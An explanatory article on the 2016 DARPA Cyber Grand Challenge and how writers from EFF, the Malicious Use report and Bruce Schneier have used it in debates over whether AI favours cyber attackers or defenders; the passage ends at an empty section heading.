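# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge in debates over AI and the cyber offense–defense balance

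## What the 2016 contest tested and what happened

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest between computer systems that attacked one another's software and repaired their own without human help. DARPA, which funds advanced research for the US military, launched it in 2013 and held the seven-system final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Writers on AI risk have since cited the result in arguing over whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

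That argument is about the offense–defense balance, which compares the resources attackers need to succeed with those defenders need to stop them. Attackers are usually thought to have the easier job because they need only one vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider seize control or steal data, while defenders have to find and fix every one. This view leaves out the effort it takes to find flaws. If automation made searching easy enough, a software maker could remove every flaw an attacker was likely to find before releasing its code, and needing only one would then be little help to attackers. But attackers could run the same search on all the software already in use, so automation could push the balance either way.

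According to DARPA's *CGC*, the agency's summary of the program, machines that find and fix flaws by themselves "may someday overturn today's attacker-dominated status quo". DARPA was concerned about how long flaws go unfixed. In its announcement on the day of the final, DARPA (2016) pointed to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that was present on many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before a fix was distributed in 2014. DARPA also cited estimates that the average flaw lasts ten months. Mike Walker, the program manager, said the contest had given "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". His claim is about whether automated defense is possible and does not address whether machines defend better than they attack.

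### One round, step by step

The contest was a form of capture the flag, a hacking game in which teams break into rivals' programs while keeping their own secure and running. More than 100 teams signed up. Of these, 28 played in a qualifier in June 2015, according to *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) by LegitBS, the group that ran the human tournament at the DEF CON hacker convention. The machines in the qualifier had 24 hours to work through 131 programs, while most human contests set about ten programs over 48 hours, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*.

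Seven entries, which DARPA called cyber reasoning systems, reached the final. Each ran on its own computer with about a thousand processor cores. The network had no outside connection, which prevented anyone outside from advising the systems and kept attacks from spreading beyond the contest.

At the start of each round, the organizers announced which programs were in play, usually fifteen at a time. Every system received identical copies and had to keep its own copies running as a service. The programs were written for the contest and supplied as binaries, the machine code that a computer runs, without the source code that a programmer would read. The organizers had planted at least one vulnerability in each program.

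The systems then searched for flaws, mostly by fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program many random or malformed inputs and watches for a crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and solves for values that would send the program down a chosen path. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the builders of the third-placed system, explains why a team would use both. A fuzzer can handle large programs but has trouble getting past a password or checksum, which random input will almost never satisfy. Symbolic execution can get past these checks, but it slows down as the program grows.

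To score, a system had to turn a crash into an exploit, an input or program that uses the underlying flaw. The organizers accepted two kinds of proof. The exploit could crash the target with agreed values in particular processor registers, which represented taking over the machine, or it could read four bytes from a protected page of memory, which represented stealing a secret. The system sent its exploit to the organizers, who launched it at the chosen rivals starting in the next round.

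Meanwhile the same system worked on a patch, rewriting the binary to remove the vulnerability, and submitted the new version. The service then went down for one round, during which rivals could download the patched program and look for vulnerabilities in it. Throughout the contest, automatic tests checked that each program still did its job and did not use much more time or memory than the original. Without those tests, a system could have easily won on defense by submitting programs that did nothing.

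### The scoring rule

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, described the formula they had designed for the final. For every program in every round, a system earned

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks, one for working correctly and one for speed and memory use. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals whose copies of the program the system exploited. During the round of downtime after a patch, availability, and therefore the whole score, was 0.

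Suppose a system is exploiting three of its six rivals on a program, which makes its evaluation 1.5, and at least one rival is exploiting it. Without a patch, it scores 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 for the round. A patch that stops the attack but slows the program enough to cut availability to 0.4 would lower the score to 0.4 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.2. The patch raises the score only if availability stays above 0.5. Even a flawless patch means scoring zero for one round, but it then raises the score to 3, so the system makes up the loss in one more round. If nobody were attacking the system, it would already score 3, and installing the patch would lose it a round's points with no gain afterward.

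Price and colleagues multiplied the scoring terms together to signal that every part of the game mattered equally. They acknowledged that other rules would have rewarded other behavior. In their qualifier, for example, a system scored nothing on a program unless it blocked at least one of the organizers' own attacks. In the final, only rivals attacked, and the security term never fell below 1. The table gives the designers' worked values for four idealized strategies, assuming flawless patches and, for the final, a single rival that does nothing.

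| Strategy | Score in the qualifier | Score in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 4 | 4 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

Pure attack went from worthless to as good as any other strategy, although nobody's hacking had changed. The organizers decided how much breaking in was worth relative to keeping others out. A high score for attackers or defenders therefore reflects the scoring multipliers as well as the machines' abilities, and the scores can't be used to determine the offense–defense balance outside the contest.

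### Results

ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize with its system, Mayhem. In the audited results (DARPA, 2016), Xandra won $1 million and Mechanical Phish, the Shellphish system, won $750,000. Team Shellphish later used the game data to count how many programs each system had broken into and how many of its own programs rivals had broken into.

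| System | Final score | Programs it exploited | Own programs that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish broke into the most programs and lost the fewest of its own, but it came third because of its patching. Its builders had guessed that rivals would exploit about 70 percent of the programs, so they had it patch nearly everything once, and it lost around 17,000 points to the downtime alone. By their estimate, it would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched only after launching its own attacks. Mayhem patched just ten programs. It also broke down and landed its last successful exploit around the middle of the game, but it won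 while doing very little because programs that nobody was attacking kept earning points.

A system that did nothing would also have done well. Team Shellphish estimated that such a system would have scored 255,678, and fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, a separate analysis of the official data, got 258,500. Either score would have earned third place and $750,000. fuzyll acknowledged that these estimates could be too high, since some exploits may have failed only because every rival had already patched, and those would have worked on an idle system. Team Shellphish doubted there were many, given how little Mayhem had patched. fuzyll attributed the result to the difficulty of the problem and the immaturity of the machines, not to the rules. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the points lost by patching clearly contributed.

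The organizers put 82 programs into the final, and the machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of them. Chris Eagle (2017), one of the scoring designers, added on a security mailing list that in at least five of the 20 the machines had found flaws nobody had planted. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, an old and well-understood kind of bug in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. But Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) reported that Mechanical Phish detected a version of the Crackaddr bug, which researchers were still failing to find automatically in 2015.

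ITPro's *Should we be worried about robot bug hunters?* reported that the machines also produced about 420 patches and found 650 flaws. The 650 figure is hard to reconcile with 20 vulnerable programs unless it includes more than proven flaws. It may include crashes, since Mechanical Phish alone found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs and wrote exploits for 15.

DARPA has variously given the length of the game as "more than eight hours", "almost 10 hours" and "nearly twelve hours". Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest data, lists 96 rounds between start and end times nine hours and 13 minutes apart, which best supports "almost 10 hours".

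### Mayhem against human teams

The next day Mayhem entered the DEF CON capture-the-flag tournament against fourteen of the world's best human teams. The organizers had rebuilt their game around DARPA's format so that a machine could play. Walker said that any finish except last would be shocking.

Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, just behind the next team's 73,368 and well behind the winners' 113,555. But LegitBS noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during play. David Brumley wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that it was beating some of them on two of the three days. Brumley was involved on both sides, as head of ForAllSecure and as a mentor to the winning human team.

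The DEF CON tournament gave imperfect evidence both for and against Mayhem. Members of both teams told Vamosi, in *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, a ForAllSecure production, that DEF CON used perhaps a dozen very hard programs where DARPA had used many easier ones. The tournament's software also swapped the sender and receiver labels on network traffic. The human players noticed and mentally corrected for it, but Mayhem couldn't interpret the traffic until one of its builders spent a night fixing the problem, so it needed human help during the tournament. But the winning team's players also remembered a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, which they thought would be miserable to exploit. While one of them was still working on it, Mayhem attacked them with a finished exploit for the same bug.

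### Distance from real networks

Walker acknowledged the machines' limits. In the Department of Defense's *DARPA*, a news report from the award ceremony, he compared them to Stanley, the car that won DARPA's 2005 race for self-driving vehicles but could not have handled a city street. He said the 2016 systems worked only on a very simple research operating system and found bugs that were less complex than those in real software. That operating system offered programs seven basic services and no way to store a file. Team Shellphish thought this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the day. Teams could also design their machines knowing that every program contained a flaw, which nobody auditing real software can assume.

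The contest overstated defenders' abilities most in patching. A system that wrote a patch could have it running two rounds later, within minutes. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today’s cybersecurity risks*, a commentary on the contest, explains how little this resembles the work of a company's security team. Vendors seldom let customers alter their code, so a system that finds a flaw in a purchased product has to wait for the vendor to fix it. When the fix arrives, the team may have to hold it for a weekly or monthly maintenance slot, and some servers are so fragile that teams avoid changing them at all. Outside ordinary offices, some equipment runs code from the 1990s. None of this slows attackers, whose exploits work on every machine they can reach until someone installs the patch on it. On this evidence, automated flaw-finding would carry over to the real world sooner than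 automated patching, which is bad news for DARPA's hope, at least in the short run.

The designers represented the drawbacks of patching with one round of downtime, which was enough that several teams lost more by patching than they gained. But the penalty was the same for every program. All seven systems also had the same hardware, and all of them attacked and defended at once. The contest therefore did not show how much more a defender would have to spend to hold off an attacker with a given budget, which is the comparison that matters for the offense–defense balance.

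### Why people called it AI

The finalists had little in common with today's AI models, which learn from vast amounts of data. Brumley reported that Mayhem found 67 percent of its bugs by fuzzing and the other 33 percent by symbolic execution, so none came from machine learning. The split understates the role of symbolic execution, which often reached a promising part of a program before the fuzzer took over. Every finalist used the same open-source fuzzer, AFL, which repeatedly alters its inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the program. People wrote the rules for all of these methods, and Brumley said that a machine of this kind looks only for the sorts of vulnerability it has been programmed to look for.

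Still, people called the machines AI at the time, which was defensible under an older use of the term. The field has long included programs that search and deduce without learning anything, such as chess computers. The 2016 systems searched enormous spaces of possible inputs and decided unaided how to allocate their computing time and when a patch's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. DARPA's own term for them included the word "reasoning". Defense One wrote of seven "AIs", and Brumley later described the contest as a test of whether anyone could build "AI systems" to find and patch flaws, in an article that BINUS University's *The machine triumphed in DARPA’s Cyber Grand Challenge* reprinted in part. Companies that build large language models became involved only in DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, for which *SoK* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft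 and OpenAI as collaborators.

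## Two early warnings: the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Malicious Use report

On the day of the final, three staff members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published a blog post about where this kind of research might lead. Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ* (2016) named them as Nate Cardozo, a senior staff attorney, Peter Eckersley, the chief computer scientist, and Jeremy Gillula, a senior staff technologist. Their post describes the final as still under way, so its argument doesn't depend on who won or how. Eckersley and Gillula had raised the same concern ten weeks earlier in a meeting with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Open Philanthropy's notes of that meeting, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), record that they thought someone could in theory turn a successful contest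 entry into malware.

### The worm and the thermostat

EFF began by saying that the contest was in principle a small step beyond the fuzzing that Google and Microsoft already did. It said the contest could give defenders tools to scan all their exposed software and help patch it, which might reduce attackers' usual advantage.

But the contest machines also wrote and launched exploits. Cardozo, Eckersley and Gillula imagined an attacker using similar tools to create, perhaps by accident, a modern version of the Morris worm. That worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, was a graduate student's attempt in 1988 to measure the size of the internet, and it crashed the network for several days. Eckersley and Gillula told Open Philanthropy that malware would now have to attack hundreds of vulnerabilities in different systems to do as much damage. Collecting that many by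 hand would be a huge job, but a worm that could discover its own zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) wouldn't need anyone to do it.

Automatic patching, the other half of the contest technology, is the obvious defense. EFF expected it to fail in many cases because the patch could not reach the device. Some devices store their software on a chip that can be updated only through a physical connection. Others could be updated remotely, but the manufacturer never built an official channel for doing so. Even where a channel exists, manufacturers often stop issuing security updates while people are still using the product. EFF singled out Android phone makers, mobile carriers and Google for this.

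EFF considered two ways around the problem. A manufacturer could release a worm that breaks into its customers' devices and repairs them, but customers would not expect the break-in, and it might violate US computer crime law. Alternatively, a machine on the network could block attacks before they reached a vulnerable device. People familiar with the contest had suggested to EFF that such filters might be one of the contest's long-term aims. Because a filter has to read the traffic, it works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the network's owner has set up every device to let a firewall decrypt it, and both arrangements have serious security problems.

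The last step in EFF's argument was about which devices attackers bother with. Finding a way into an unpopular model of internet-connected thermostat, for example, might take days or weeks, few people own one, and a hijacked thermostat is of little use to anybody. Roughly, an attack is worthwhile when the number of devices times the value of each is greater than the cost of finding a flaw, which isn't the case for the thermostat. Automated discovery lowers that cost and lets an attacker go after a whole class of devices, such as everything built on a certain type of processor. Tea kettles, gas pumps and traffic lights might then be worth attacking.

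The thermostat's maker can use the same search on its next model, but that doesn't protect the thermostats already installed. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about a transition, which is how EFF presented it. EFF's concern was that a worm would learn to attack these devices before people had replaced them with ones that can be updated. The length of that transition depends on how long people keep old equipment and whether manufacturers build update channels into new equipment, and the contest gave no information about either.

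### What EFF asked researchers to do

EFF did not want the research to stop, and it doubted that anyone could stop it. It did not ask for regulation either. It wanted researchers to think about misuse as they built their tools, and it suggested some questions for them:

- How hard would it be for someone with the source code of a patching tool to turn it into an attack tool? This depends partly on whether the tool only finds inputs that crash a program or goes on to write exploits.
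- Which kinds of systems does the tool work on, how common are they, and how easily can people patch them?
- What is the worst that could happen if the code leaked to a hostile state or a ransomware gang, or if the tool escaped onto the internet?

The answers would determine the precautions, from encrypting the researchers' disks to working only on computers with no network connection. EFF thought extra precautions were probably unnecessary for the 2016 systems. Those systems wrote exploits, but only for a simplified operating system that DARPA had designed partly so that nobody could use the tools on real software without significant changes.

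EFF was concerned about later contests using everyday software. It proposed that researchers first meet online for an "Autonomous Cybersecurity Asilomar Conference", named after the 1975 meeting in California at which geneticists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The researchers would write their own safety guidelines, which would also reassure the public. ForAllSecure was already thinking about real software after its win, writing on Reddit that it hoped to use Mayhem "to check the world's software for bugs", according to Engadget's *Hacking and AI* (2016).

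Engadget's columnist called the post a moral panic over "a glorified bug-finding competition" and objected that people with bad intentions don't follow rules. That is a fair point against relying on guidelines, which can't stop a government from building its own tools. But guidelines could still make a careful laboratory's tool less likely to leak, and EFF had not promised more.

The worm EFF described does not need to teach itself new skills. It has to search for flaws, exploit them and copy itself, and the contest machines could already do the first two on their own operating system. Other people nevertheless took comfort from the machines' inability to learn. ForAllSecure said that Mayhem could not teach itself anything beyond finding, exploiting and patching bugs, and Morris (2016), in *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation*, noted that such programs do not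 learn as they run.

ForAllSecure had a better answer to the problem of neglected devices, suggesting that a system like Mayhem could add protections to the software of a smart fridge made by "some sketchy company", or to very old government code. Because such a system can patch a binary, it might not need the company's cooperation to write the fix, though somebody would still have to install the new version on the fridge.

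Computing power is a bigger difficulty for the worm scenario. According to the Department of Defense, Walker said at the award ceremony that the contest machines used a huge amount of computing power on small example programs. A worm running on a thermostat would not have that much computing power. An attacker could run the search on large computers elsewhere and send each new exploit to the worm, but defenders could then look for the connection and cut it.

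### Two sentences in a hundred pages

Eckersley returned to the subject in February 2018, when he and 25 co-authors published a much longer study. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveyed how people might use AI to harm computer systems, physical safety and politics. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. EFF, one of the organizations that released it, described the interaction between AI and computer insecurity as "one area of particular concern".

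The report is about a hundred pages long, and its main text has two sentences on the contest. They appear in the background to the digital security discussion, in a paragraph on governments' interest in AI. The first describes the event. In the second, Brundage and colleagues concede that the winner "fared poorly when facing off against human security experts" but agree with the hosts that such capabilities will improve rapidly. They expect this especially as people apply recent advances such as deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

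An appendix mentions the contest twice more, as a model for future exercises. Brundage and colleagues noted that many fears about AI and cyberattacks were still hypothetical, and they valued the contest partly as a way to get evidence. They suggested contests covering more kinds of attack, including attacks that trick people, to find out how much skill various attacks and defenses take and how well they work.

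The Malicious Use report's argument about attackers was mostly about the labor that attacks require. An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many people and being convincing. A generic phishing email, which tries to trick the recipient into revealing a password or sending money, takes little effort but rarely works. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one person and writes a message for them, works better but takes time and skill. If AI did the research and writing, attackers could send tailored messages to many people. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but as an early sign they cited researchers at the security company ZeroFox, whose automated system wrote personalized tweets that got a high rate of clicks.

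The Malicious Use report predicted that automated flaw-finding would ease attackers' labor shortage in the same way. It also predicted that attackers would go after targets that had not previously been worth the effort, a more general version of EFF's thermostat argument.

Defenses can also scale, as when one company's spam filter protects everybody who uses its email. Brundage and colleagues expected governments and major corporations to get new defenses first, since they have the most to lose. Small businesses, individuals, poorer states and companies slow to adopt technology would have to wait until somebody built the defenses into common products or sold them cheaply. The incentives are also poor, since the victims of an attack launched from thousands of hijacked devices usually can't secure those devices.

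In one of the report's fictional scenarios, neural networks make fuzzing more effective, which at first helps major corporations and some governments. After a year or two, criminals use the same methods to keep ransomware called WannaLaugh supplied with dozens of new exploits. Up-to-date computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data and equipment. Operating-system makers finally have their users' machines break into infected ones and remove the malware, but this permanently disables millions more devices. The ransomware avoids the computing problem of EFF's worm because the attacker supplies its exploits from outside, and the operating-system makers' response is much like the repair worm that EFF had warned about.

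The evidence shows only that some of the same people had the same concern, not that the 2016 post shaped the 2018 report. Eckersley is fifth in the report's author list, which is ordered by contribution, and Helen Toner, who is fourth, took part in the Open Philanthropy conversation in 2016. But Brundage and colleagues did not cite the post or say who wrote the scenario or the sentences on the contest. They did cite a 2014 essay on unpatchable devices by the security expert Bruce Schneier, so they could easily have got the idea another way.

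### Did the report predict that attackers would win?

Brundage and colleagues stated in their summary that they had not resolved the long-run balance between attackers and defenders. They focused on attacks likely to appear soon "if adequate defenses are not developed". Cussins (2018) left out this condition in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. She wrote that AI-enabled attacks "will outpace traditional cyberattacks", but this compares new attacks with old ones and leaves open how well defenders will do.

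Brundage and colleagues were fairly hopeful about software in the report. They thought defenses would probably prevail where solutions were visible, needed little new coordination and suited existing incentives. They expected computers to be easier to secure than people, who can be manipulated, and they called automated defense one of the best hopes against automated hacking. They worried about attackers, but they did not use the contest to show that attackers have or will have the advantage.

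### From a weak showing to rapid improvement

They used the machines' loss to human experts to support a forecast, but it is weak evidence. The loss alone does not justify expecting fast progress, because machines that had reached a dead end would also have lost. It was not much of a reason for pessimism either, because Walker had predicted it, writing in *Machine vs. Machine*, the summary of a 2015 talk, that the first generation would be unable to "meaningfully compete against expert analysts".

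The hosts' optimism drew heavily on analogies. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker compared the final to the Wright brothers' first flight. At the award ceremony he said that technology descended from Stanley, the 2005 self-driving car, was now on American streets. People remember these prototypes because the technology worked out, but many others led nowhere. Progress after Stanley was also slow. Eleven years passed between its win and Walker's speech, while Brundage and colleagues limited their report to technologies already available or plausible within five years. DARPA's next step was less ambitious about autonomy. OODA Loop's *Human AI Augmentation Is the Future of Cyberdefense* (April 2018) described the agency's new CHESS program, which combined computers with human experts, as the contest's natural successor.

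Brundage and colleagues could have made a better argument for rapid improvement from a list elsewhere in the report. It gives features that make a task promising for AI, including a perfect simulation of the task and short-term signals of progress. Hacking has both to some degree, since a computer can run the target program millions of times and every crash is a clear signal. But they did not apply the list to hacking. They also cautioned against expecting near-term progress on any particular task, and noted that much of robotics had changed far less than image recognition or game playing.

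Capabilities did grow, as AI systems in 2025 and 2026 clearly show, although the report's five-year period had ended by then. The forecast was less accurate about the method, deep reinforcement learning. This would have been a new approach, since the finalists had relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution. The report's closest evidence was a program that used reinforcement learning to alter malware until antivirus software stopped detecting it, which is a different task from finding flaws. The later progress came mainly from large language models, which first learn by predicting text. The forecast was still partly right, because developers usually then train these models further with reinforcement learning.

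The report's two sentences on the contest do not address whether attackers would gain. The contest's hosts agreed with Brundage and colleagues that such systems would improve, but expected defenders to benefit. Walker was confident that the contest would "speed the day when networked attackers no longer have the inherent advantage". He asked his audience to imagine getting a text message from a system that had just found a flaw in their document reader and written a patch for it. Brundage and colleagues could accept that such systems were coming and still worry about attackers, because the first businesses to get that message would probably be large ones.

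## Bruce Schneier's changing forecasts, 2018 to 2026

Like Walker, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, predicted in 2018 that defenders would gain. He has revisited the forecast many times since, sometimes citing the 2016 contest.

Schneier had already brought up the contest at a Boston conference in December 2017. According to AIwire's *Fending off AI Armageddon*, he called it "your biggest harbinger" of military AI systems that are smarter than people. He also told the audience that the best computer had beaten the worst human team, but that computer, Mayhem, finished last. He may have been thinking of the periods when Mayhem was ahead of some teams, and he gave the correct result in later essays. In the same talk he argued that restricting the technology would gain a couple of years at most, so people should try to build defenses before attackers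 had the matching tools. He was optimistic that they would succeed.

### The 2018 argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), Schneier explained why AI might help defenders. He divided security work into what computers do well and what people do well. Computers work quickly and at enormous scale, so they can launch an attack in milliseconds and infect millions of machines. Defenders rely on people, who reason well but slowly, to tell real attacks from false alarms, understand what is happening and respond. Schneier concluded that defense was worse off "precisely because of the human components" and so had more to gain if AI took over the human work.

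Schneier expected AI to bring defense "up to par with offense" but not ahead of it. He also warned that many of his details were probably wrong and that AI would likely create new asymmetries nobody could foresee.

The argument works only if defense has more human work to replace than offense does, and Schneier did not show this. He listed finding new sorts of vulnerabilities among the things people do well, and attackers need that too. A month earlier, Brundage and colleagues had also started from the limits of human labor, but they worried that automation would ease the attackers' labor shortage. Both effects are plausible, so the balance depends on which side's shortage was worse and which side automates first. David Rudling, a commenter on the essay, thought attackers would gain unless software makers paid for large-scale AI testing, which he doubted they would do.

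Schneier did not mention the contest in the essay, although the essay appeared in an issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy* devoted to the subject. IEEE Computer Society's *Hacking without Humans Call for Papers* (2016) opened with the seven machines in the final and gave March/April 2018 as the publication date. The same issue carried *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), an article by the builders of the third-placed system. Schneier's first example of what AI might do, finding vulnerabilities and then automatically exploiting or patching them, is close to a description of the contest. But the contest's results would not have helped his case much, because several finalists lost more points by patching than they gained.

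### The ten-year guess

Schneier based a forecast on the contest in *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay that Harvard's Belfer Center published in April 2021. He expected machines to improve every year while human teams stayed much the same, and guessed that machines would routinely win hacking contests in "less than a decade". In *Robot Hacking Games* (2022), he recalled the guess as "about a decade" and wrote that, five years after the contest, he had no idea whether it was still on track. If the decade is counted from the contest, the deadline was August 2026, while the 2021 wording allows until 2031.

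He was unsure partly because DARPA had "inexplicably" never repeated the event. Researchers were still working separately on finding, exploiting and patching flaws, but he thought there was something uniquely powerful about a contest that combined all three. He wrote that only China held such contests, with at least seven since 2017.

Schneier had learned of the Chinese contests from *Robot Hacking Games*, a report by Dakota Cary, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Cary (2021) traced the contests back to DARPA's. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a Chinese government think tank, had noticed that Mayhem was briefly ahead of some human teams. He called this the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", after the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and urged China to develop similar machines.

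The first Robot Hacking Games took place in Wuhan in late 2017. Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, including one of DARPA's finalists. A Chinese military academy won. A source told Cary that one Chinese team had simply copied a DARPA contestant's open-source code. China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Education helped oversee the first three contests, and the military became more involved after that. At a 2021 contest run by a military laboratory, some teams consisted of two people and an automated system.

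Cary also said that DARPA had never planned a second Cyber Grand Challenge, because the agency uses its grand challenges to spur innovation and find the best technology at a single point in time. It moved the research on automated exploitation and patching into separate programs. (The AI Cyber Challenge was still two years away.) Schneier ended his 2022 essay by predicting that the Chinese military would be the first to learn whether he was right. Too few details have come out of China for outsiders to tell whether it has.

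The closest public tests come from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. Pogorelec (2026) reported on two of them in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. In November 2025, the company's NeuroGrid contest gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and AI-assisted teams. Across the whole field, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5 percent, the ratio fell to 1.69, although the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

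Human teams in the company's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark could include AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and 17 of the top 25 teams did, so the event was not a match between people and machines. The accounts registered to agents earned only 4.6 percent of the points. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025, but the organizers had also changed the set of challenges. The strongest teams were the most likely to bring agents, so their high placings do not show how much the agents helped.

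In both contests, teams raced to solve set challenges. Mayhem, by contrast, played without human teammates in 2016 and had to defend itself as well as attack. Schneier's guess looks about right for ordinary teams, which were well behind AI-assisted ones in late 2025. The best human team was still ahead then, but AI models have since become much better at hacking, so that result is a poor guide to who would win now.

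### Attackers first, defenders later

In the 2022 essay, Schneier slightly misstated his 2018 forecast about attack and defense. He wrote that he had predicted AI would benefit defense more, "at least in the short term", but the 2018 essay did not include that qualification. On timing, he had only quoted Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones, which, if anything, suggests that defenders would have to wait.

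In a 2023 interview for Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, Schneier was reluctant to say when fully autonomous AI hackers would arrive, but thought it would probably be sooner than anyone expected. Two years later, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) began *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* by announcing that AI agents were now hacking computers, and gave examples from that summer. The AI company XBOW had reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a site for reporting flaws, by submitting more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months. Anthropic had caught someone using its Claude model to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand.

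Adkins and colleagues called this "well beyond" what AI could do at the 2016 contest. The comparison is fair, because the 2016 machines never had to find their way through a real company's network. Adkins and colleagues warned that the new tools could shift the balance completely in favor of attackers. They also thought defenders could no longer assume, as they long had, that there would be time to install a patch after a flaw became public.

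But they made the warning conditional on defenders failing to develop new uses of AI, and they described what those uses might be. Researchers would first get better tools for finding flaws, and large organizations would then run them continuously. Developers might build the same search into their work and patch most flaws before release. Eventually an organization might patch software it had bought without waiting for the vendor, which would raise the question of who is liable if the patch breaks something. They described all of this as speculation.

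Schneier said he was deliberately taking an optimistic view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026). "Instant software" is his name for programs that an AI writes on demand for one user, who may delete them afterward. He expected new software of all kinds to favor defenders if AI could remove the easy-to-find flaws during development. Attackers would then concentrate on legacy software, old programs that people still use but rarely or never update. He was less confident that AI could patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching often takes broader testing and understanding. He left open how quickly AI would write reliable patches and how quickly customers would install them.

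That month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected organizations. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan asked which side would benefit and answered "the defense eventually, probably". They thought phones, web browsers and major internet services would do well because their makers can check and patch them easily, unlike cars, fridges and electrical transformers. They said there might be "a few years of constant hacks" before things settled down. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (May 2026), Schneier wrote that finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them, which made the short term more dangerous. He still expected defenders to have the advantage in the end, because AI would get better at writing secure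 software.

His later essays have not changed this forecast. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), he warned that AI lets people with little skill carry out serious attacks, and that openly available models will spread without safeguards. He added that any solution would involve using AI for defense. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (October 2026), he was more optimistic than Matthew Green that ciphers would withstand AI, because cryptographers tend to build them stronger than necessary. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (November 2026), adapted from his August DEF CON keynote, is mostly about AI finding loopholes in tax codes and other systems of rules.

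### Did he change his mind?

Schneier expected AI to help defense more in the long run in 2018, and he still did in May 2026, when he went further and predicted an advantage for defenders instead of parity. His short-run forecast has changed, at least compared with how he described it in 2022, when he remembered predicting an early benefit for defenders. He now expects attackers to benefit first. He does not acknowledge the difference in his essays of April and May 2026.

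Schneier's reasons changed more than his conclusion did. In 2018 he thought defenders would gain because machines would take over slow human work, including responding to attacks. By 2026 his main reason was that machines could remove flaws from software before anyone could attack it. This argument holds even if attackers were as short of skilled people as defenders were, but it requires defenders to find nearly all the flaws that attackers could find.

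*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the hopeful case that attackers will run out of zero-days if defenders find every flaw. The essay also treats it as reasonable to think that each new generation of models will find more elaborate flaws, in which case the supply would not run out. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 90 percent of them. If attackers independently find 10 percent of the original flaws, they will have about ten that nobody has fixed, which is more than enough for an attack. Defenders fare much better if both sides use similar models that tend to find the same flaws, provided the defenders search first.

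Defenders might also search better than attackers because they know their own systems. Schneier relayed this argument in a blog post, *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*. Miessler expected attackers to have the advantage for three to five years. After that, he thought, defenders' AI would have enough inside knowledge of an organization's software to overtake the attackers, though less advanced security teams would need much longer.

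### Which defensive work still needs people

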